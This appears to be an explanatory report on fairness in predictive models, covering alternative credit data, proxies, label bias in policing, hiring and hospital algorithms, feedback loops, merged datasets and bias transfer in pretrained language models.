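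Lenders use the term alternative data for information outside the usual credit file, such as rent payments or the device someone uses. The best-known test of such data is *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020), which studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent goods first and asked for payment within 14 days. The study used ten details that any website can record, including the type of device, the email provider, the time of purchase and whether the customer's name appeared in the email address.

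They compared predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who paid. Guessing gives 50%. The credit bureau's score reached 68.3%, the ten details 69.6%, and both together 73.6%. Customers whose names appeared in their email addresses were 30% less likely to default. The difference in default rates between iPhone and Android users was as large as that between customers with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile.

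A person's phone probably predicts payment because it indicates income. Earlier research had found that owning an Apple device was among the best predictors of a high income. Income is not a protected trait in this report's sense, but it differs between protected groups. Zhou and colleagues cite the German study as an example of the danger because, in their view, such details correlate closely with socio-economic variables that act as surrogates for protected groups. Berg and colleagues found that the details were not simply proxies for age, gender or region. These positions are compatible, since a feature can correlate with a group and still predict default within it. But Berg and colleagues' checks did not settle the question for ethnic origin, and they themselves expected regulators to examine whether such data act as proxies for banned information.

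Companies other than lenders also use these details. The British car insurer Admiral admitted in 2018 that it charged customers more if they had Hotmail addresses, according to the same study.

Better prediction can widen gaps between groups even when no proxy is involved. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) uses both traditional and machine-learning models to predict defaults on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the change to machine learning. The new models might have pieced together race from other features, which the researchers call triangulation, or fitted the true relation between, say, income and default more closely, which they call flexibility.

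A flexible model can disadvantage a group without inferring who belongs to it. Suppose 2% of high-income, 4% of middle-income and 12% of low-income borrowers default, with equal numbers at each level. A model that can only fit a straight line predicts 1%, 6% and 11%, while a flexible model predicts all three rates correctly. The flexible model lowers the predicted risk for middle-income borrowers and raises it for low-income borrowers, so a group with many low-income members is worse off. In a simple model of the credit market, Fuster and colleagues found that machine learning increased the differences in interest rates both between and within groups. They attributed the increase mainly to flexibility, so removing proxies would have prevented only a smaller part of it.

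More recent figures also show higher accuracy alongside wider gaps. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. None of the models used sensitive traits as inputs.

| Model | AUC | Approval rate of the marginalised group, divided by that of the others |
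|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple traditional model | 73.4% | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 79.2% | 0.58 |

Both ratios fall well below the American four-fifths threshold. With the simple model, members of the marginalised group who would have repaid were 16.5 percentage points less likely to be approved than others who would have repaid. That gap is more troubling than the ratio because it compares people who turned out to be equally creditworthy. But it does not prove that the model used proxies, since an ordinary predictor such as low income can produce such a gap if it is more common in one group. Alcarva defined the group by ethnicity and economic position together, which makes the two especially hard to separate.

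### The case for more data, including the protected trait

A person with no credit history looks risky to a traditional lender because the lender has no record to assess. In the German study, 15,580 purchases came from customers whose credit history was too short for the credit bureau to compute a score. The ten details predicted these customers' defaults about as well as they predicted other customers' defaults, with an AUC of 72.2% compared with 69.6%. Berg and colleagues suggest that such data could help some of the two billion adults without access to formal credit, though they are cautious about applying results from Germany to poorer countries.

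After the shop began using customers' digital details, default rates fell, but the share of customers who could buy on credit stayed about the same. Customers with low bureau scores and good digital details gained access, while those with medium scores and poor details lost it. Whether this helped or harmed a protected group depends on who was in each set of customers. Refusing credit can also be a harm in itself. The ACPR notes that financial rules have often protected customers by requiring firms not to lend or sell to them, whereas the EU's AI Act puts more weight on the risk of excluding them.

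There is also a good argument for giving the model the protected trait, at least during training. Prince and Schwarcz recommend a method that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor published in 2011. Suppose that a prepaid plan adds 5 percentage points to the risk of default within each group, and that members of group B default 10 points more often than others with the same plan. Someone outside group B without a prepaid plan has a 10% risk of default.

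1. A model that cannot see group membership predicts 20% for prepaid customers and 11.4% for the rest. It credits the plan with 8.6 points, of which 3.6 really belong to group membership.
2. The lender trains the model again with membership included. It now finds the right values, 5 points for the plan and 10 for membership.
3. When scoring applicants, the lender gives everyone the same value for membership, the population average of 0.2. This adds 2 points to every prediction. The results are 17% for prepaid customers and 12% for the rest.

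Two applicants with the same phone plan now get the same score whatever their group. The difference in average predicted risk between group B and everyone else falls from 2.6 points to 1.5. Some difference remains because group B has more prepaid customers, and prepaid customers are somewhat riskier even within the same group.

Other methods try to reduce the gap directly, whatever its cause. Alcarva tried reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence so that group and outcome are no longer linked in the data. This raised the approval ratio to 0.85 but lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Another method, adversarial debiasing, trains a model so that a second model cannot predict people's groups from its outputs. It gave a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 76.5%. It was more accurate than the simple model that left out the trait, and its approval rates were more equal, so leaving out the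 trait was a poor way to protect people, at least for this lender.

All these methods need data on who belongs to which group. Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge that collecting such data has risks. A firm that learns how well a protected trait predicts losses may be tempted to use it, and a court may object to any use of the trait, even one meant to prevent discrimination. The calculations are also much harder for complex models than for a phone plan and one group.

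### Evidence that would tell a proxy from a legitimate predictor

The most direct test for a proxy is whether the feature still predicts the outcome among people of the same group. If its effect disappears once the analyst accounts for group membership, the feature was a proxy; if the effect only shrinks, it was partly one, like the phone plan in the last example. Analysts should also run this test on the model's finished score, because a combination of features can reveal a group even when no single feature does so clearly.

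An analyst needs to know which group each person belongs to, but often doesn't. Kallus and colleagues note that US lenders are not allowed to collect race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, so auditors rely on estimates such as BISG. In the earlier example, 40 of the 48 people with both the prepaid plan and the supermarket belong to group B. If a lender approves 24 of the 48 and the auditor doesn't know who belongs to group B, the data fit very different outcomes. The lender may have approved all 8 outsiders and only 16 members of group B, which gives approval rates of 100% for outsiders and 40% for group B. Or it may have approved no outsiders and 24 members of group B, which gives rates of 0% and 60%. Kallus and colleagues prove that this uncertainty arises in general, except under unrealistically strong conditions, and they recommend reporting the whole range of possible disparities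 instead of a single figure.

Lenders also see repayment only for the people they lent to. A feature may predict default well among approved customers but poorly among those the lender has always turned away, and the records would not show the difference.

A plausible causal explanation is another kind of evidence. Prince and Schwarcz discuss life insurers that analyse applicants' photographs. Stained teeth may indicate smoking, which shortens lives, but it is hard to think of a cause of early death that a hairstyle could indicate. New York's financial regulator has required life insurers to give a causal explanation when they use certain outside data. This requirement can catch absurd features, but people are good at inventing causes after the fact, so a plausible explanation should count for less than a test within groups.

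Both kinds of evidence depend on the label recording what the decision-maker cares about. If a hospital's model predicts the cost of care as a stand-in for need, a feature can predict cost accurately in every group and still fail to predict how ill people are.

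## Outcomes borrowed from another institution's records

A hospital that predicts cost when it wants to know about illness has a problem called label bias. Organisations run into it when they want to predict one thing, such as who will commit a crime or do a job well, but train a model on something else that another institution recorded, such as arrests or past hiring decisions. Label bias exists when the record captures the real outcome at different rates in different groups. In the police file described earlier, for example, an offender from group B was twice as likely as one from group A to have an arrest on record.

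Rambachan and Roth (2020) showed in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that records from the same prejudiced officials can make a model harsher or more lenient towards the group those officials targeted, depending on which label the developer chooses and who is in the training data. The usual summary, "bias in, bias out", is therefore only partly right.

### Three models from one set of police searches

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 100 people in each group carry contraband. Police search 100 people from group A and find 40 carriers. They search 300 from group B and find 60. A developer could train three different models on these records.

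| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | Only people whom police searched | 40 of 100 = 40% | 60 of 300 = 20% |
| A search | Everyone | 100 of 1,000 = 10% | 300 of 1,000 = 30% |
| A search that finds contraband | Everyone | 40 of 1,000 = 4% | 60 of 1,000 = 6% |

The true rate is 10% in both groups. A model trained only on people whom police searched rates group A as riskier, while the other two models rate group B as riskier. The last model in effect treats everyone police didn't search as innocent.

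If police had searched only the 100 most suspicious people in group B, as they did in group A, they would have found about 40 carriers there too, and all three models would have rated the groups equally. Prejudice led them to search another 200 people who looked less suspicious, and they found only 20 more carriers. Those extra searches lower group B's hit rate from 40% to 20%, and raise its search rate from 10% to 30% and its rate of recorded carriers from 4% to 6%.

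Rambachan and Roth call the first effect bias reversal and the other two bias inheritance. In their model an officer gains 1 from finding contraband, pays a cost c for each search, and gets an extra payoff τ (tau) from searching a member of the disfavoured group. The officer therefore searches when

- group A: estimated chance of contraband ≥ c
- group B: estimated chance of contraband ≥ c − τ

With c = 0.25 and τ = 0.17, for example, the thresholds are 25% and 8%. A larger τ lowers the threshold for group B, and when a threshold falls, the average risk of the people above it falls or stays the same. A model trained on those people will therefore predict less risk for group B the more prejudiced the police were. If police searched everyone in group B, the model would correctly predict 10% for that group, while still predicting 40% for group A.

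The same logic applies where prejudice produces fewer records instead of more. Suppose managers hire 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A but only the best 100 of 1,000 from an equally able group B, and 60% of the hires from A and 80% of those from B perform well. A model trained on employees' performance will favour applicants from group B. A model trained to predict whom the managers would hire will favour group A, with predicted hiring rates of 30% for A and 10% for B. According to Rambachan and Roth, developers of hiring software commonly use the human decision as the label, so their models could well inherit prejudice from those decisions. Their result also implies the converse, that a model trained on the performance of people admitted under affirmative action could be less favourable to the group the policy helped.

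### When reversal fails

Reversal requires four conditions. First, outcomes must be recorded only for people the decision-maker selected, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Second, the decision-maker must apply a different threshold to one group. Third, the decision-maker must know something useful that is missing from the data, such as how a pedestrian was behaving. If the police in the example had picked people at random, they would have found 10 carriers among the 100 and 30 among the 300, and the model would have predicted 10% for both groups. Fourth, the recorded outcomes must be true. If an officer plants evidence on members of group B, the data has label bias and the theorem no longer applies.

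Deleting race from the model's inputs leaves the results unchanged if other features reveal it perfectly. If they reveal it only partly, the gap between groups can widen or narrow.

Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They kept only the stops that led to a search, and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the information hidden from the developer. They then "undid" half of the searches, using thresholds with varying degrees of bias against African Americans. As the bias grew, the model trained on searched people placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of its predictions, while models trained on the other two labels placed more there. This confirms that the mathematics works on realistic data, but it does not establish how New York's officers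 chose whom to search, because the researchers built the bias themselves.

An Asian micro-lender gave researchers much rarer data on whether people it would normally have rejected repaid their loans. The company's staff judged applications by hand for loans of about $450, and approved 44% of 311,200 applications between January 2015 and September 2017. For one month the company approved every applicant. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, used that month to measure how often staff would have approved people who went on to repay. They estimated that the staff favoured women, partly from preference and partly from beliefs about who repays.

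| Staff decisions | Women's approval rate minus men's, among good payers: staff | The same gap: machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 9.69 points | 7.49 points |
| Both biases removed | 2.48 points | 5.57 points |

The model, trained on the loans that simulated staff approved, kept much of the gap. The gap shrank when the staff's biases were removed from the simulation, so the model had inherited part of it, even though the training data covered only approved borrowers. The other 5.57 points remained without either bias and so were not inherited. These results are consistent with the theorem, because reversal depends on private knowledge and the simulated staff decided only from recorded facts plus random noise. Still, they show that a developer should not count on reversal to cancel out prejudice.

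### How spending came to stand for illness

The best-documented case of label bias comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained the inputs and predictions of one widely used product at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later outcomes. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured.

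The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically identified for the programme patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Spending seemed a reasonable label because sicker patients generally cost more, insurers already hold the figures, and one aim of the programme was to save money. Using it was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

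Black and white patients with the same score went on to have almost the same costs, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. This happened because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the lower costs, but they point to earlier research on barriers such as transport, work and childcare, on distrust of the health system, and on how doctors treat Black patients.

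They then trained three new models the same way, each on a different label, and checked who scored in the top 3% of patients held back from training.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
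| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile of risk, and made predictions of cost modestly less accurate. The same research is better known for a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, but none of the models the researchers trained reached 46.5%. They calculated that figure by replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill.

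Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Within each score band, choosing patients at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%. This reduction was measured in a test on the company's data, not in hospitals using a revised product. The researchers hoped to build the change into a later version.

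Regulators in New York told Optum, the UnitedHealth Group company behind the software, to stop using it or produce evidence against the findings, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database. Milliman, which sells rival risk models, announced it was examining them for the same bias in Medicare data. Attention has since spread from how patients are chosen to how insurers are paid. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) proposes two algorithms for distributing money more fairly in Medicare Advantage, a programme of private insurance plans with over $450 billion in annual spending.

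### Why a fairness test can miss label bias

The hospital software would have passed a test that compared its predictions with actual costs in each group. Any test that checks predictions against biased records has this weakness. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a company that trains a model to predict applicants' future performance reviews and then checks its fairness against other reviews. Earlier research has found that such reviews are often discriminatory.

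Suppose that 50 of 100 employees in each group do good work, but managers give good reviews to all 50 in group A and only 30 of the 50 in group B. A model that predicts every review correctly identifies 100% of the well-reviewed employees in both groups, so it looks fair. But it identifies 100% of the employees who do good work in group A and only 60% of those in group B.

Fawkes and colleagues examined standard datasets that researchers use to test fairness methods on real decisions, and judged that 69% have a label that stands in for something else. One contains the records behind COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its label depends on whether the authorities recorded a new offence, so people who reoffended without being caught are labelled as not having reoffended.

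### Feedback loops in predictive policing

In the examples so far, a model is trained once on biased records. Predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there, can keep adding to its own training data. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past patrols recorded 40 incidents in district A and 60 in district B.

1. The software takes the records as a measure of crime and assigns 40 of the next 100 patrols to A and 60 to B.
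2. Each patrol comes across one incident on average, because crime is equally common in both places.
3. Police add 40 incidents to A's records and 60 to B's, for totals of 80 and 120.
4. The software sees the same 40:60 split and assigns the next patrols in the same way.

The new data seem to confirm the forecast, and the original error persists. The error grows if the software sends every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime. After 100 patrols, B has 160 incidents on file and A still has 40, because no patrols went to A to record more.

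Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) analysed this process in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They compared it to drawing a coloured ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. They showed mathematically that when two districts differ in actual crime, allocating patrols in proportion to recorded incidents eventually sends nearly all of them to the district with more crime. Suppose B has 50% more crime than A and each district starts with 50 recorded incidents. A fair split of patrols would be 3 to 2 in B's favour. But B's records grow faster both because it has more crime and because it gets more patrols. By the time A has 200 recorded incidents, B has about 400, and the patrol split is 2 to 1 and still widening.

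Ensign and colleagues propose discounting incidents that police found because they were already patrolling the area. In the example with equal crime, the software could keep each incident found in B with a probability of 40%, which is A's share of patrols, and each incident found in A with a probability of 60%. It would then add an average of 24 incidents for each district (60 × 0.4 and 40 × 0.6), and the records would move towards the true, equal rates. Reports from residents slow the feedback loop because they enter the records without a patrol, but the researchers found that these reports do not stop it entirely.

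Drug offences are especially prone to this problem because they seldom have a victim who calls the police. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug crime records from Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national survey. Drug use was spread far more evenly across the city than the police records suggested. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial forecasting system, on the records. It would have sent police mainly to places that already appeared often in the records, and Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents. The simulation is good evidence of what such software does with such records, but it does not measure what happened in a city that adopted it.

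### Wrong labels compared with missing people

A common explanation for unfair models is that they were trained on too few examples of some group. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared this problem with label bias. They altered the training data in seven datasets, including loan records, census data and medical images. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group. In others they changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, for example by marking high earners as low earners. They always tested the models on unaltered data.

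The table gives some of their results. Each figure is the percentage-point gap between the groups in how often the model correctly identified people with the favourable label.

| Data and groups | Unaltered | Whole group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Crime by community, race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
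| Employment, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Reoffending, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

Removing a group from the data entirely often made little difference, probably because the features predicted the outcome in much the same way for everyone. In the income data, changing one label in five did as much damage as leaving out every woman.

The employment and reoffending data are exceptions because their other features reveal race only weakly, so a model cannot apply the falsified labels to one group alone. In the employment data, the falsified labels led the model to predict worse outcomes for both groups. In the income data and the X-rays, where other features revealed the group almost perfectly, the false labels harmed the group they had been assigned to. Removing the strongest proxies reduced that harm.

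Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when labels are even mildly biased, it may be better to leave the affected group out of training. The evidence for this is weaker. With 20% of labels changed, the gap was smaller in six of eight comparisons when the group was left out, but only one of those differences clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs.

The ranking of the two faults also has limits. Removing 20% of a group and changing 20% of its labels are not obviously equal harms, and the "unaltered" data already had biases, including the missed offences in the reoffending records. The experiments also do not rule out cases where more examples fix the problem, as with the smile detector that improved with more pictures of women. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend that developers with only a little good data on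 a disadvantaged group use it to test models rather than to train them.

### Finding a better label

In the hospital case, the researchers kept the same software and changed only what it predicted, which was possible because the hospital had diagnoses and test results as well as bills. The new label was better but imperfect, because a chronic condition is recorded only after a doctor diagnoses it. Patients who have trouble getting care may therefore look healthier than they are, and a count of conditions can repeat some of the bias in the spending figures.

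Often nobody has recorded the outcome that matters. No database lists everyone who committed a crime, and "a good employee" is partly a matter of opinion. Even when an outcome could be observed, the organisation's own decision may have prevented it, because a rejected applicant never gets to show how well she would have worked. The micro-lender avoided this problem by approving everyone for a month. A lender can absorb the losses on small loans, but a hospital cannot ignore need when it assigns scarce nurses, and police cannot search a whole city to collect better data.

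Standard checks do not always reveal that a better label is needed. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the hospital software would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. The check has to start from the purpose of the decision. If a hospital wanted to find expensive patients, predicted cost would be the right label, and the dispute would be about whether that aim is fair.

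Developers can train models on several plausible labels and compare who gets selected, as Obermeyer and colleagues did and as Ceccon and colleagues recommend. If the results differ greatly, the developer needs to justify the choice of label. This comparison doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that a method called AEquity identified the least biased of the three health labels using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. But comparing labels only helps if at least one of them is reasonably sound. If arrests, charges and convictions all begin with the same patrols, they may produce similar results and still misstate who offends.

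When only one flawed label exists, an analyst can still work out how much its errors could matter. Fawkes and colleagues do this by assuming that up to a certain share of labels is wrong and calculating the worst unfairness consistent with the data. When they allowed 5% of labels to be wrong and 5% of the population to be missing, the worst case for one model trained to be fair on income data was the largest disparity possible on the measure used. Comparisons of selection rates were less sensitive to these problems because they do not use the label, but for the same reason they cannot show whether the right people were selected. Narrowing the range of possible unfairness requires outside knowledge about the errors. With reoffending records, for instance, an analyst might assume that every recorded offence happened and that all the errors are offences the police missed, but the resulting bounds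 are only as reliable as that assumption.

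## Merged training data and reused models

Even when every label is correct, a model can learn a false pattern if its developer combines records from places that differ. Hospitals, lenders and employers pool data because each has too few records. For the same reason, many developers start from a pretrained model, which another organisation has trained on far more data. Both practices can bring patterns from one setting into decisions in another.

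### How merging can create a difference between groups

Suppose hospital A has 1,000 patients, of whom 20% belong to group X, and 10% of the patients in every group are ill. Hospital B also has 1,000 patients, but 80% belong to group X and 50% of every group are ill, perhaps because other hospitals send it their hard cases.

| | Ill patients in group X | Ill patients outside group X |
|---|---|---|
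| Hospital A | 20 of 200 = 10% | 80 of 800 = 10% |
| Hospital B | 400 of 800 = 50% | 100 of 200 = 50% |
| Merged file | 420 of 1,000 = 42% | 180 of 1,000 = 18% |

Within either hospital, a patient's group is unrelated to illness. In the merged file, members of group X are more than twice as likely to be ill, but only because most of them went to hospital B. This is a spurious correlation, an association that holds in one dataset but doesn't reflect a real connection, so it may not hold elsewhere.

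A model trained with each patient's hospital as an input would give group no weight. If the merged file has no column for the hospital, the model will predict 42% for members of group X and 18% for everyone else. If doctors then order a further test for anyone above 30%, they will test everyone in group X and nobody else. At hospital A they will test 180 healthy members of group X unnecessarily, and at hospital B they will miss all 100 ill patients outside the group. Group membership stands in for the missing hospital column, just as the prepaid phone plan discussed earlier looked predictive because it stood in for the group membership the lender had deleted.

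A common fix is balancing, which means discarding records until the outcome is equally common in both sources. The developer could drop healthy patients at random from hospital A until half of those left are ill. That leaves 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, and about 20 of the healthy ones belong to group X. In the new merged file, 420 of the 840 members of group X are ill, as are 180 of the 360 others, so the rate is 50% in both groups. This removes the false pattern but discards 800 of the 2,000 records. The model will also predict a 50% risk for hospital A's patients, of whom only 10% are ill, so hospital A would have to correct the model's scores before using them.

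### Chest X-rays from four hospitals

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how merging datasets affects real models. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, each from a different hospital system and containing between 100,000 and 243,000 images. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained one model on a single hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's. They tested each model on new images from both hospitals, so adding the second hospital's data should have helped.

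The researchers divided the test images into four groups (ill and healthy patients at each hospital) and compared models by their accuracy on whichever group scored lowest. Adding the second hospital's data to the training set lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%.

The likely reason is that the models use the hospital as a shortcut. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital, a model can improve its predictions by recognising that hospital's images and predicting illness more often for them. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom this shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others, which would not have happened if the model had only become better at reading lungs. Removing the hospital's name from the file would not prevent the shortcut, because a model can recognise the hospital from the image. A model shown only the central 8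 by 8 pixels of an image could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.

Merging hospitals' data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but often hurt with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so a model gains more from basing its predictions on the hospital. For most diseases, adding data from a hospital with a much lower rate of the disease did the most harm.

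Balancing the data helped, but not reliably. In 45 of the 47 cases where merging had done harm, balanced data gave better results than unbalanced data, but only 33 of those balanced models beat the model trained on one hospital's data. Balancing worsened results in 26 of the 61 cases where merging had helped, probably because it discarded images. The researchers therefore advise developers to check accuracy separately for each source and outcome, and to test balancing as one option.

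The groups in this study were hospitals and diagnoses, not races or sexes. The study is strong evidence that models use where a record came from, but how much that harms a protected group depends on which hospitals its members attend.

### Which hospital's records to add

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) looked for a way to choose data sources in advance. They predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, where the share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53%. Adding one hospital's records raised the AUC, the measure of accuracy used earlier for credit models, by 8 points at a second hospital and lowered it by 1 point at a third.

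Extra data gives a model more examples but can also make the training set less like the patients the model will be used on. Suppose a single number, a distance, measured how much each hospital's patients differ from the target hospital's, and a training set's distance were the average across its records. With 1,500 records from the target hospital (distance 0) and 1,500 from a hospital at distance 0.4, the training set is at distance 0.2. Adding another 3,000 records from the second hospital raises that to 0.3. Real measures of distance don't average this way, but Shen and colleagues prove that, under more general conditions, adding a new source also moves the training set further from the target if the source differs enough from it.

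To estimate the distance between two hospitals' data, Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess which hospital a record came from. If the classifier does little better than chance, the data are similar. The greater the distance, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other, though the correlation was modest (−0.30). Differences in patients' age, race and sex did not significantly predict this performance. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised AUC from 84.2% to 85.5%, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 82.6%. Shen and colleagues recommend choosing similar sources rather than adding all available data.

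This advice did not reliably help the worst-served patients. At one hospital, adding the three most similar sources raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 58% to 83%. At another, it lowered that group's accuracy from 75% to 50%. The researchers attributed the drop to small samples, which is plausible because the second hospital's patients were 96% white, and a test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients.

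*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) used the same 12 hospitals and looked at each racial group separately. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, every added source improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly every source reduced it for patients whose race the hospital had recorded as "other". At another, accuracy rose for white patients but sometimes fell for Black patients.

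Two intuitive rules for choosing a data source had no reliable effect on accuracy for the group they were meant to help. The first was to choose the source with the most patients from that group, or the highest share of them. The second was to choose the source where the group's patients were most similar to the target hospital's, which applies the 2024 advice to one group at a time.

Tan and colleagues found that mean discrepancy was a better guide. This is the gap between the share of a group that a model predicts will die and the share that does. If 10% of a group's patients die and the model predicts death for 30%, it must be wrong about at least 20% of them. The researchers recommend adding the data source that most reduces this gap, and then calibrating the model. Calibration adjusts the model's scores after training so that, for example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk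 of 20% do die.

The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the source that turned out best or worst for each group.

| Source added | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, without calibration | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Best, with calibration | +3.4 | +2.8 | +8.7 |
| Worst, without calibration | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst, with calibration | −5.9 | +1.2 | −13.0 |

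Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing the source and calibrating work best together. Their figures support this only in part. Choosing a good source clearly mattered more than calibrating, but results for Black patients were slightly better without calibration, and when the source was a bad one, calibration made results worse for Black and other patients. A hospital also would not know beforehand which source was best. To find out, it would have to train a model with each candidate source and compare the predictions with outcomes for enough of its own patients in every group.

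The team repeated the exercise with departments of a Boston hospital as the sources. Adding emergency patients to the training data for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points and raised it for white patients by 1.6 points. But the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients, so that drop amounts to less than one patient.

### Why fairness may not survive a move

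A model can also become unfair when an organisation uses it somewhere new, even if its training data stays the same. This is one effect of distribution shift. Suppose a model detects 90% of severe cases of an illness and 50% of mild ones, whatever the patient's group. At the first hospital, half of the ill patients in both group X and group Y have severe cases, so the model detects 70% of the ill patients in each group. At the second hospital, severe cases make up 25% of the ill patients in group X and 75% in group Y, so the same model detects 60% of the ill patients in group X and 80% in group Y.

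In that example only the mix of patients changed, but the meaning of a feature can change too. If nurses at the second hospital record a key symptom less often for patients who need an interpreter, the model will miss more of those patients even if they are just as ill. An audit at the first hospital would have found neither problem. Buyers therefore need to test a model on their own patients, applicants or borrowers, however good the vendor's test results were.

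### The bias transfer hypothesis

A language model is trained to predict words in text, usually enormous amounts of it from the web. That text contains stereotypes, such as the assumption that surgeons are men. Developers adapt the model to a task by fine-tuning (training it further on examples of the task) or by prompting (giving it written instructions without changing its weights, the numbers inside the model).

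In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into harmful behaviour after the model is fine-tuned for a task. In what they call a weaker version, the pretrained model at least mostly determines such harms. If this is true, a firm that adapts someone else's model depends on the original developer to remove the bias, but if the fine-tuning data matter more, the firm can do much of that work itself.

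The researchers tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. One task was to identify people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. An employer could use such a classifier to find candidates. The researchers measured the pretrained model's bias by how strongly it linked "he" or "she" to each occupation. They measured the finished classifier's bias by comparing how often it recognised, say, surgeons whose biographies had used "she" and surgeons whose biographies had used "he".

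Then they altered the pretrained model by adding random noise, applying a method that removes gender associations from its representations of words, or replacing it with an untrained copy. None of these changes had much effect on the classifier's bias after fine-tuning. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise male surgeons as female ones, however strongly the researchers had applied the debiasing method. The version with no pretraining had much the same pattern of bias, though it was less accurate (80% against 86%).

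The fine-tuning data explained far more than the pretrained model's bias did. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's relative success with women. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as debiasing had reduced it for nurses was associated with a 0.5% rise.

Correcting the fine-tuning data was also difficult. Equalising the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation had almost no effect, because the other words in the two groups still differed. In a second task, spotting abusive comments on Wikipedia, the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned certain identities, such as "gay", from the fine-tuning data. This reduced the bias only when the model had no pretraining. The pretrained version classified the single word "gay" as abusive, probably because of how people use it on the web. Pretraining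 therefore did matter, most visibly for identities that the fine-tuning data didn't mention. The human ratings of the comments may also have had label bias.

In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) of Wells Fargo repeated both tasks with a similar model, BERT. They also found that balancing the pronouns failed. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 words that the model treated as closest to "he" or "she". With the ordinary pretrained model, bias fell in every occupation, because these words had acted as proxies for the pronouns.

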